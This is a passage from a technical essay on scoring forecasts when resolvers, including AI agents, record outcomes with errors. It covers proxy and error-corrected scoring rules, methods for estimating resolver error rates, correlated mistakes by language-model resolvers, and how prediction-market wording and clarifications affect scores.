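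Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, started from a different problem, which was how to score forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who forecasts whether people will reach Mars by 2030 may not want to wait until then for payment. Their solution replaces the outcome with a proxy, an estimate of the event's probability that is available now:

1 − (r − proxy)².

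They prove that this rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. Individual proxy values can be far from the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, a proxy that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0 is unbiased.

In their experiments, Witkowski and colleagues averaged the forecasts on each question, pushed the average towards 0 or 1, and used the result as a proxy for the outcome. They tested this on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting project for the US intelligence community. The proxy scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as Brier scores based on the actual outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy will be slightly biased, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it.

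The resolver's record is a biased proxy, since it averages 0.73 when the event has probability 0.80. The error rates can remove the bias:

proxy = (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1).

For the bridge, this is 1.118 if the resolver enters 1 and −0.059 if it enters 0, and it averages 0.80. These values are not probabilities, but the proof for squared distance still works.

This proxy connects the surrogate score to the converted report. The penalty on a converted Brier report is

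(0.05 + 0.85r − z)² = 0.7225 × (r − proxy)²,

so it is the proxy penalty multiplied by a constant. The surrogate Brier penalty works out as r² − 2r × proxy + proxy. It differs from the proxy penalty only by an amount that depends on the record and not on the report. If forecasters all answer the same questions and the error rates are constant, the two methods therefore rank them identically. They also need the same number of questions to tell two forecasters apart. Converted scores vary less, but the differences between forecasters shrink in proportion. The logarithmic versions have no such simple relationship and can produce different rankings.

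### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Suppose the website corrects for error rates ê0 and ê1 that may differ from the true ones. Multiplying A by q and B by 1 − q and collecting terms gives an expected surrogate score of

p̂S(r, 1) + (1 − p̂)S(r, 0), where p̂ = (q − ê0)/(1 − ê0 − ê1).

This is the clean expected score of someone whose belief is p̂, so p̂ is the best report if it lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the best report under the Brier score is 0 or 1, whichever is closer to p̂. The best report is the same when the website converts reports, because the forecaster wants the converted report to equal q.

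This is the formula for recovering a belief from an uncorrected report, and it is equally sensitive to the rates. If the website assumes a false-negative rate of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the bridge forecaster should report 0.91, which is further from their belief than the 0.73 they would report with no correction. At this belief, overstating the false-negative rate by more than about 0.07 distorts the report more than ignoring resolver error does.

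Liu and Chen show that when a website estimates the rates from data, the corrected scores approach the ideal ones as the estimates improve, and the most a forecaster can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero. This guarantee requires a scoring rule whose slope is limited, which excludes the logarithmic score.

### How average rates reward certainty

The logarithmic score fails badly when q is below ê0. This can easily happen if the website applies its average error rates to every question. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and the question is so clear that the resolver never gets it wrong. Then q = 0.02. If the website corrects for rates of 0.05 and 0.10, p̂ = −0.03/0.85 = −0.035, and the expected score is

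−0.035 ln r + 1.035 ln(1 − r).

As r approaches 0, ln r falls without limit, so the expected score rises without limit.

| Report | Expected clean score | Expected corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.098 | 0.117 |
| One in a thousand | −0.139 | 0.243 |
| One in a million | −0.276 | 0.488 |
| One in a trillion | −0.553 | 0.975 |

The incentive arises because the score compensates forecasters for mistakes that the resolver never makes on clear questions. The website assumes that the resolver will record 5% of non-events as yes, and each such error would severely penalize anyone who had reported a tiny probability. To offset this, the score includes a bonus for a recorded no, which grows as the reported probability shrinks. A report of one in a million scores 0.81 if the resolver records a no and −15.4 if the resolver records a yes.

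The same thing happens at the other end of the scale when q is above 1 − ê1. With a perfect resolver and these assumed rates, every forecaster with a belief below 0.05 or above 0.90 can always gain by reporting a more extreme probability. The substitution that *Properization* recommends cannot repair the score, because there is no best report to substitute.

Natarajan and colleagues state their original result only for bounded losses, which rules out the logarithmic score for reports near 0 and 1. Even with the correct error rates, a report of exactly 1 would receive an infinite reward for a recorded yes and an infinite penalty for a recorded no, so its average score is undefined.

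### Limiting the damage

The Brier score is bounded, which makes the problem much smaller. In the example above, moving from 0.02 to 0 raises the expected corrected Brier score by only 0.0018. But the best report is still 0, so a website that needs to distinguish 2% from 0.1% would lose that information.

If the website accepts only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, the corrected logarithmic score stays finite, but forecasters whose beliefs fall outside that range cannot report them. A forecaster who believes 0.02 still gains by reporting 0.01, but only by 0.035.

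Cutting off corrected scores that leave the original range removes the incentive to report honestly, even if the error rates are right. Suppose the website caps the surrogate Brier score for the bridge at 1. A report of 0.755 already earns 1 for a recorded yes, so a higher report earns no more for a recorded yes and less for a recorded no. Everyone with a belief above 0.755 should then report 0.755, and similarly, everyone with a belief below 0.19 should report 0.19.

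Converting reports also removes the unlimited reward. With assumed error rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the website converts a report of 0 to 0.05 and a report of 1 to 0.90, so their logarithmic scores are finite. A forecaster who believes 0.02 on a clear question still does best to report 0, but the expected score is only 0.012 higher than for reporting 0.02.

A website that is unsure of its error rates can assume low ones. If neither assumed rate exceeds the true rate on any question, q lies between ê0 and 1 − ê1, so p̂ stays between 0 and 1. Assuming low rates leaves some of the noise uncorrected. With assumed rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the bridge forecaster's best report is 0.763, about halfway between 0.73 (no correction) and 0.80 (full correction).

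Error rates can be estimated separately for each question type, so that questions that are easy to resolve don't share rates with difficult ones. Polymarket's dispute rates vary more than tenfold with the source of the answer, so a single pair of error rates is unlikely to fit every market. But this leaves fewer questions for estimating each type's rates. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which covers pilots' reports of icing and tornado spotting, takes its error model from gold-standard data or expert opinion.

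Converted Brier reports with cautious error rates for each question type seem safest for a website that is unsure of its error rates. If the website also needs to compare averages across years, it can calculate surrogate scores separately and publish them without basing payments on them.

### Corrected scores in weather forecasting

The error-corrected scores that Ferro developed for weather services work the same way. For yes-or-no events, the corrected Brier score is the surrogate Brier score written as a penalty. In the bridge example, a report of 0.80 receives −0.031 for a recorded yes and 0.675 for a recorded no. Ferro also shows how to construct corrected scores in general for events with several categories.

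For numerical forecasts, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean μ and variance v. The ordinary penalty for a recorded value x is (x − μ)²/v + ln v. If the measurement error is independent with mean zero and variance ω², it adds ω² to the expected value of (x − μ)², so subtracting ω² from that term removes the bias. When the truth has variance 2 and the record has variance 3, the expected corrected penalty is lowest at a forecast variance of 2.

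Wessel, Spuler and colleagues applied corrected scores to AI weather models in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026). They compared forecasts of extreme heat over land in 2022 from two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with those from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of simulations, and the share that exceed a threshold is the forecast probability. A temperature counted as a record if it was above the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

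The researchers could treat either the starting state of the Centre's high-resolution forecast or ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record temperatures and the high-resolution data 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The high-resolution data miss 49% of the records if ERA5 is right, and ERA5 misses 60% if the high-resolution data are right.

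The ranking depended on which data the forecasts were scored against. Both AI models beat the physics-based ensemble at every threshold against the high-resolution data. For forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 24% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Against ERA5, the three were nearly equal at moderate thresholds, and the physics-based ensemble was ahead at the highest ones. Both AI models had been adapted to the high-resolution data, and they gave high probabilities to many records that appeared only in that data. Those forecasts counted as false alarms against ERA5.

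Wessel and colleagues then calculated corrected Brier scores, treating each dataset in turn as a noisy record of the other. The AI models scored better both ways, so the correction reversed the ranking at the highest thresholds for forecasts scored against ERA5 and left it unchanged for those scored against the high-resolution data.

They couldn't use Ferro's original formula because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the forecast once the truth is known. That assumption fails because, when the temperature is close to a threshold, forecasts tend to be uncertain and the two datasets are more likely to disagree. They instead used a version from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023) in which the error rates depend on the forecast. They estimated these rates separately for each month and for ten ranges of forecast probability.

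This version is unbiased but no longer proper, because a forecaster can change the correction by reporting a probability in another range. Suppose the website applied it to the bridge question, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both ranges and a false-negative rate of 0.10 for reports from 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.20 for reports from 0.70 to 0.80. If the question's true false-positive and false-negative rates stay at 0.05 and 0.10, a forecaster who believes 0.80 expects a score of 0.84 for reporting 0.80 and 0.90 for reporting 0.79. This doesn't matter when researchers evaluate finished forecasts that nobody tailored to the score, but it would matter in a tournament or if developers used the score as a training reward.

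When ERA5 is treated as the truth, the corrected score is supposed to estimate how the forecasts would do against ERA5. But at the highest thresholds, the AI models did better on the corrected score, while the physics-based ensemble did better when the forecasts were scored directly against ERA5. Pooling probably explains some of the difference. The error rates are pooled across all locations, although the datasets disagree most over mountains and coasts, and records are so rare that most forecasts fall into the lowest range of probabilities. Wessel and colleagues also warn that the estimates are unreliable where 1 − e0 − e1 is below 0.05, and treat them there as diagnostic only.

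Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide better evidence for the AI models' lead. Neither AI model was trained directly on these measurements, although both datasets incorporate them. When scored against the station measurements, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was better than the physics-based ensemble's by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was better by 7% and 16%.

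## Measuring how often resolvers are wrong

A website that corrects its scores for resolver error needs good estimates of e0 and e1, because correcting with poor estimates can be worse than not correcting at all. It can ask an expert to check a sample of its rulings, or it can have several resolvers answer the same questions and count how often they agree.

### Checking a sample by hand

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) audited an automated resolver in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In autumn 2025 they had web-searching AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions on subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and space launches. In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro each resolved every question, and an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved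 100 of the questions, chosen at random.

The expert disagreed with the automated system on four of the 100 questions. The system had recorded one yes that should have been no and one no that should have been yes, and it had scored two questions that it should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because their calculation treats every possible error rate as equally likely before the check. The expert would have annulled three questions because the data were unavailable, and the system annulled one of these. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one question, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures.

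The 4.9% is neither e0 nor e1, because it includes missed annulments and combines both kinds of wrong answer. In the full set, 29% of the questions resolved yes. If the sample had the same mix, it contained about 28 events and 69 non-events, with one mistake in each group. Applying the same calculation to each group gives these estimates:

| Rate | Mistakes found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
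| False-positive rate e0 | 1 in 69 | 2.8% | 0.3% to 7.7% |
| False-negative rate e1 | 1 in 28 | 6.7% | 0.8% to 17.8% |

The false-negative rate could therefore be 1% or 18%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a reader who saw a report of 0.73 would infer a belief of 0.72 if the false-negative rate were 1%, and 0.88 if it were 18%.

The audit also depends on the expert being right. An expert who misjudged one question in fifty would make a perfect resolver appear wrong 2% of the time. A second expert could recheck the four disagreements, but this would not reveal questions that the system and the first expert both got wrong.

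### How many questions to check

If the website checks n questions on which the event happened, its estimate of e1 has a standard error of √[e1(1 − e1)/n]. To measure a false-negative rate of 0.10 to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, it needs 864 such questions. Non-events can't be used to estimate e1, so if 29% of the questions are events, the website has to check almost 3,000 in total. That sample would include more than enough non-events to measure e0 equally well.

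The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that speed, the work adds up as follows.

| Margin of error for e1 | Events needed | Questions to check | Hours of work | Belief inferred from a report of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 138 | 480 | 100 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| ±0.02 | 864 | 2,980 | 650 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| ±0.01 | 3,457 | 11,900 | 2,600 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

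Checking a few hundred questions is enough for a rough correction, but a precise one takes several thousand. The 100 questions in the January audit would give a margin of about ±0.11. A website that wants separate error rates for different categories, such as sports and court cases, needs a full-size sample for each.

Choosing carefully which questions to recheck can reduce the work of estimating the error rate. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and mistakes are probably more common among those. The website could check all 131, add a random sample of the other 1,368, and weight the results by the size of each group.

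A check for wrong resolutions has to include the questions on which the agents agreed. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of such additions and assumed there were none. Bosse and colleagues found that agents had the most trouble with databases that require filling in a search form and with events that would have received little press coverage. Missing such an event produces a false negative, which a checker who looks only at questions resolved yes will never find.

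### Estimating the rates from agreement

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which forecasters predicted whether more than 6,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if tested again. Researchers planned to test only about 250 of them, so the project scored some of the forecasts with surrogate scores, which can use other forecasters' answers in place of a missing outcome.

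This requires the error rates of those answers, and Liu and Chen found a way to estimate them without knowing any of the true outcomes. Suppose that three resolvers with the same error rates answer every question on a website without consulting each other. Let π be the share of questions on which the event happened. If the resolvers' mistakes are independent once we know whether the event happened, then

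share of yes answers: m₁ = π(1 − e1) + (1 − π)e0

share of pairs agreeing on yes: m₂ = π(1 − e1)² + (1 − π)e0²

share of triples agreeing on yes: m₃ = π(1 − e1)³ + (1 − π)e0³.

If the event happened, each resolver answers yes with probability 1 − e1, so two independent resolvers both answer yes with probability (1 − e1)².

The website can count the three shares, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. To solve them, write u for 1 − e1, the chance of a yes when the event happened, and w for e0, the chance of a yes when it didn't. Multiplying out gives

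m₂ − m₁² = π(1 − π)(u − w)²

m₃ − m₁m₂ = π(1 − π)(u − w)²(u + w)

m₁m₃ − m₂² = π(1 − π)(u − w)²uw.

Dividing the second line by the first gives u + w, and dividing the third by the first gives uw. Solving a quadratic equation then gives the two numbers with that sum and product.

For example, suppose each resolver answers yes on 30.5% of the questions, a given pair both answer yes on 24.475%, and all three answer yes on 21.879%. The first line is then 0.1517, the second 0.1441 and the third 0.00683. This gives u + w = 0.95 and uw = 0.045, so the two numbers are 0.90 and 0.05.

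The website still has to decide which number is u. If u is 0.90, the error rates are the familiar 0.05 and 0.10, and the event happened on 30% of the questions. If u is 0.05, the event happened on 70% of the questions and the resolvers were wrong on most of them. Both situations produce the same pattern of answers. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more resolvers would not help to tell them apart, but that knowing whether the event happened on more or less than half of the questions would be enough. They need this information because their resolvers are forecasters competing for a score, who might all reverse their answers. A website that trusts its resolvers can assume that e0 + e1 is below 1.

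The estimates are sensitive to small changes in the counts. If all three resolvers agreed on yes for four fewer questions in a thousand and the other two shares stayed the same, the estimated false-negative rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.118 and the estimated false-positive rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.042. Errors in the estimates shrink with more questions and resolvers.

### Tests on human answers

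Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of yes-or-no questions that people had answered in earlier experiments. Since the correct answers were known, they could compare the estimated error rates with the true ones.

| Subject | True e0 | Estimated e0 | True e1 | Estimated e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals, first set | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| US state capitals, second set | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
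| US state capitals, third set | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Art prices, first set | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Art prices, second set | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The estimates are close for state capitals and fairly close for art prices, but much too low for general knowledge and skin lesions. None of the fourteen is too high. Shared misconceptions probably explain the low estimates. If most people misjudge a harmless-looking lesion, they agree with each other, and the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

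They also used data from a forecasting competition in which more than 1,000 people gave probabilities for over 100 geopolitical events during six months. The method converts each probability into a random yes-or-no answer, so a forecast of 0.80 becomes a yes with probability 0.80. Each forecaster then received a surrogate score based on other people's answers. On average, these scores were close to the forecasters' Brier scores on the real outcomes. This is encouraging for ranking forecasters on a website before the outcomes are known, but it is weaker evidence about resolvers, who often read the same few news reports.

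### When resolvers make the same mistakes

The method fails completely if the three resolvers are identical copies that always give the same answer. The shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ are then equal, and the solution is e0 = e1 = 0, however often the resolvers are wrong.

Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the true error rates are 0.05 and 0.10, but half of each kind of mistake comes from something that misleads all three resolvers at once. The share of pairs agreeing on yes rises from 24.5% to 27.4%, and the share of triples rises from 21.9% to 26.0%. The estimated error rates are then 0.025 and 0.049, because the method detects only the independent half of the mistakes. If the website corrected its scores with these estimates, the bridge forecaster's best report would be 0.76 instead of 0.80. Adding more resolvers that are misled by the same things would not help.

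AI resolvers seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same search results, then compared their answers with the exchange's rulings. The best single model agreed with Kalshi on 82.4% of the questions. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have agreed with Kalshi about 91% of the time.

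The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. All three models gave the same answer on 978 questions, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. If the models had made mistakes independently, they would have agreed on a wrong answer about seven times.

Agreement between resolvers can be a misleading guide to their accuracy. If three independent resolvers have the same error rate e for both kinds of question, they all agree with probability 1 − 3e(1 − e). Kota's models all agreed on 82% of the questions, so assuming independence would give an estimated error rate of about 6%, when the real rate was about 18%.

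Some of the shared mistakes came from the search results. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, and none of the ten sources mentioned that he had. Others came from the models reading the sources the same way. A question about whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid should have resolved yes, and the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this figure but answered no, because no source stated that the bill had become law. Separate searches might prevent the first kind of mistake, but probably not the second.

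Kota also tested debate by letting the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%, with about 80 more wrong answers than a simple majority vote produced. The models revised only 88 answers, making 45 worse and 43 better, so most of the gap must have existed before the debate began, perhaps because the two systems used different instructions. Kota attributes the low accuracy to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but this can't be the main reason.

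Bosse and colleagues used stronger models that could search the web, and these made far fewer mistakes. Their results also suggest that varying the instructions and the model makes resolvers more independent. Two of their Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. All five annulments came from the Opus agent, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. The Opus agent saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents had disagreed, so it could not annul any others.

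Agreement between models still helps decide which rulings a person should check. When Kota's models all agreed and were more confident than usual, they were right on 97.9% of 563 questions. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. A website could accept the first group automatically and send the split votes to a person, as long as it also checks a random sample of the first group. About twelve of those 563 answers were wrong, and checking only for disagreement or low confidence would have missed them.

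### Predicting which rulings will be disputed

If a website knew in advance which questions would be disputed, it could reword them or check their rulings first. In October 2026, Mahrous studied 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts to test whether information available at listing predicts disputes, and put the dispute rate at 0.31%. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposed outcomes up to 1 September 2026. That is a rate of 0.20% per proposed outcome, but a single market can have several proposals.

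Mahrous fitted a statistical model to predict disputes from a contract's topic, wording, rules and source. The model had an AUC of 0.78, which means that it gave a randomly chosen disputed contract a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time. That is much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but disputes are so rare that most contracts with high scores never had one. Average precision, which measures how heavily disputes are concentrated at the top of the ranking, was 0.012, compared with 0.003 for a random order. A reviewer who read the riskiest 5% of contracts would read about 26,500, find 450 disputes and miss nearly 1,200.

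The individual risk factors also have small absolute effects. The odds of a dispute rise 23% for each extra school grade of reading difficulty, so a contract written three grades above a typical one has a risk of about 0.58% instead of 0.31%. The source matters more, with contracts that have no identifiable source facing 4.9 times the odds of a dispute compared with those that resolve from an automatic data feed. Disputes were also more common, at 1.64%, in markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word.

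Language models did much worse at this task in an April 2026 test. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, combined 549 disputed Polymarket events with 549 undisputed ones and asked four models to tell them apart. The models saw each event's rules and dates, along with twelve worked examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and the least accurate, GPT-4o, was right 40% of the time.

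A score of 40% on 1,098 events is too low to be bad luck, so GPT-4o must have picked up a real signal and used it in the wrong direction. It may have treated clauses about postponements and ties as a sign of careful drafting, whereas Mahrous found that contracts with such clauses have more disputes. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mainly on what happens after a contract is written. The AUC of 0.78 suggests that the contract itself contains useful clues, but that a model needs many past disputes to learn them.

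The language models did better once a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues gave five models access to web search and asked them to resolve 259 disputed markets whose final rulings were known. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched 89.6% of the rulings, and the worst matched 71.4%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a model could have found the result in a later news report. They also didn't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering no. Even if 89.6% is a fair score, it measures how well the model predicts the voters, who can be wrong and may have money at stake.

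### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

Polymarket's 0.31% does not measure the share of rulings that are wrong. A trader can challenge a correct outcome and lose the vote. In a dispute over vague wording, both answers may be defensible. A wrong outcome can also stand because nobody noticed it, or because nobody had enough at stake to put up the money a challenge requires.

Very different error rates can produce the same dispute rate. Suppose that 2% of proposed outcomes are wrong, and that traders challenge 10% of the wrong outcomes and 0.1% of the correct ones. The dispute rate is then 0.30%. It is also 0.30% if only 0.1% of proposed outcomes are wrong, a twentieth as many, and traders challenge all of the wrong ones and 0.2% of the correct ones.

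To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to check a random sample of the undisputed rulings. If errors are as rare as in the second case, the sample would have to be large, because a check of 1,000 rulings would most likely find none.

### Resolver error in close contests

Small error rates matter most when forecasters are nearly equal. Bosse and colleagues compared several language models' forecasts on their 1,499 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest Brier penalty, at 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini at 0.155. To check the ranking, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every one. But all the resamples used the same recorded answers, so this check can't detect the resolver's mistakes.

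The resolver was built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, and a model may well make the same mistake when it resolves a question as when it forecasts it. If 2% of the recorded answers were wrong, as in the audited sample, and Gemini's forecasts on those questions were 0.2 closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's, Gemini's score would improve relative to GPT-5's by 0.008, or about half of its lead. Gemini would still be ahead under this pessimistic assumption. A similar bias could cancel the gap of 0.006 between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

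The contest between people and AI systems on Metaculus is even closer. In each tournament, the site compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Metaculus reported that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, with a 95% interval from 11 to 29. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and was 0.26 that summer.

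A point is a hundredth of a unit of logarithmic score, so one wrong ruling can outweigh a lead of this size. Suppose the bots report 0.97 and the professionals report 0.90. If the resolver enters a 1, the bots gain 7.5 points on the professionals, and if it enters a 0, they lose 120. A mistake on this question would therefore move the gap between them by 128 points, or 0.43 points per question when averaged over the 297 questions Metaculus scored in its spring tournament.

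Resolver error can favour a timid forecaster over an accurate one, as in the bridge example, so mistakes on many questions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose each event in a series has a 95% chance of happening, and one team correctly reports 0.95 while the other cautiously reports 0.90. The table shows the first team's average lead when both kinds of resolver error are equally common.

| Error rate (e0 = e1) | Lead of the correct team, in points per question |
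|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.33 |
| 3% | −0.35 |
| 5% | −1.69 |

An error rate of about 2.5% is enough to erase the better team's lead. The January audit doesn't rule out such a rate for either kind of mistake, even though the system it examined was right about 95% of the time.

In the summer contest, chance matters much more than resolver error. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies that the lead of 0.26 points has a standard error of about 3.2. The data are compatible with a lead of about six points for either team. The contest would need roughly 600 times as many questions for a lead of 0.26 to be twice its standard error. More questions would not remove the bias from resolver error. If the two teams differed in confidence as in the table, an error rate of 0.4% would shift the result by 0.26 points.

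## Gaining score from how a question is worded

A forecaster can raise their score by studying how questions are written, choosing which ones to answer, or, if the website allows it, writing the claims themselves. None of this requires learning more about the world or influencing the resolver. Some of it is a useful skill, but some of it makes a score a poor measure of how well somebody predicts events.

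### Reading the rules behind the headline

A question's title is a summary, and the resolver applies the rules underneath it, as Polymarket tells its users. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform". She appeared briefly at halftime, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance, but under Kalshi's rules, dancing or appearing on stage didn't count without singing or playing an instrument. It was unclear whether she had sung, so Kalshi settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes.

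A forecaster who had read both rulebooks would have reported a lower probability on Kalshi, even with the same expectations about the show. Using the rules this way is legitimate skill, because they were public in advance and determined which event counted. The same is true of the New York temperature contracts, which rely on different weather stations. The platform can reduce the advantage by defining its terms where everybody will see them. Steptoe's *It's Not On The House* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Cardi B contracts, also advises platforms to name the evidence they will use and disclose how they will handle unclear cases.

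### The Strategy contract

Sometimes even the written rules are a poor guide to how a question is resolved. Strategy, a company that holds more than 800,000 bitcoins, had disclosed no sales since December 2022. Polymarket offered a series of contracts on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by a given date. According to Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, the contract for 31 May would resolve yes if Strategy sold any by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. The main sources for deciding this were information from the company and blockchain data.

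On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Trading was still open, and the price of yes rose from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 yes shares at about 76 cents each, thinking the profit was risk-free. At 1 p.m. Polymarket stated on the market page that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The price of yes fell below one cent within seconds.

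Traders twice challenged the proposed answer of "no", which sent the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no". A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports losses of $3.8 million across 1,838 accounts. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved "yes" without a dispute.

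As with the North Korean missile contract after the launch, the price after the filing depended almost entirely on the expected ruling. Suppose two forecasters had submitted scored reports at noon. One relied on the filing and reported 0.99, which earned a Brier score of 0.02. The other knew no more about Strategy but knew how Polymarket had ruled in earlier cases, and reported 0.20, which earned 0.96.

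### Are clarifications fair?

Polymarket defended its note by saying that clarifications keep rulings consistent with a contract's stated terms and intended meaning. Under Polymarket's policy, UMA's voters should consider a clarification, but it cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) presents clarifications as a way to keep rulings fair when something unexpected happens. Experienced traders added that Polymarket had previously ignored information released after a deadline. They argued that some markets might never settle if late news could count.

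That is a good argument for a cutoff for evidence, but the cutoff could come a week after the event's deadline. The original rules set a deadline for the sale but not for news of it. Under the clarified rule, a sale on 31 May could count only if Strategy announced it within hours or somebody spotted it on the blockchain. Galaxy owned yes shares and so had a stake in the answer, but the original wording supports its view that the note was a retroactive rule change.

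A well-informed trader could have predicted the ruling from the precedents. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* is an archive of implicit rules for cases that the written criteria don't cover. Galaxy says that UMA's voters treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. A 20-year-old student who lost $35,000 told the Journal that he had known only the contract's plain language.

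Clarifications are uncommon. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 clarifications by market creators across 185,550 Polymarket questions, or about one for every 120 questions. Most came after the request for a ruling opened but before anyone proposed an answer. These requests can open long before the outcome is known, so the figures don't show how often a clarification followed the decisive news.

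A trader can also look for questions that will need a clarification. In early 2026, after US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, Kalshi asked who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June. Most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 16 March a trader wrote on Kalshi's forum that they had found "a serious mispricing opportunity", and the next day told a Kalshi employee that the rules were unclear. Maduro's contracts surged after Kalshi announced on 15 April that he would win if the contract expired that day, because Venezuelan institutions still recognized him as the constitutional president.

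Kalshi replied that traders can't profit from reporting an ambiguity because they can't predict the clarification. But a trader can expect to profit without being certain of it. If Maduro's contract cost 15 cents and the trader thought he had a 30% chance of winning, they would expect buying it to double their money on average.

Someone who predicts a clarification is honestly forecasting the recorded outcome, but the forecast gives readers little information about Strategy or Venezuela. Galaxy suggests that platforms label each contract when they list it to show whether it depends on the event or on confirmation of the event, and forbid later changes to that standard. Fixed criteria did not prevent the dispute over North Korea's missiles, but this label would have settled the Strategy question in advance. Closing the market at the deadline would also have protected everyone who bought after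 reading the filing.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster who may skip questions can raise their average score by answering only where they know the resolver's habits. Suppose a website has 100 questions like the one about buses and bicycles, each with a 0.2 chance of a full opening and a 0.5 chance of a partial one. For 50 of the questions, the forecaster knows whether the resolver is strict and never counts a partial opening (20 questions) or lenient and always does (30 questions). For the other 50, they know only that 60% of resolvers are lenient.

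The best reports are again 0.2 for a strict resolver (expected Brier score 0.84), 0.7 for a lenient one (0.79) and 0.5 for an unknown one (0.75).

| Questions answered | Number | Average score | Total gain over reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| Known resolvers only | 50 | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| Known strict resolvers only | 20 | 0.84 | 1.8 |

The forecaster knows equally little about every bridge, but can raise their average from 0.78 to 0.84 by leaving 80 questions blank.

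*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves a general version of this. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.84, where higher is better, should skip every question whose chance of resolving yes is between 0.20 and 0.80, even if they know that chance exactly. Any report between 0.40 and 0.60 would lower their average whichever way the question resolved.

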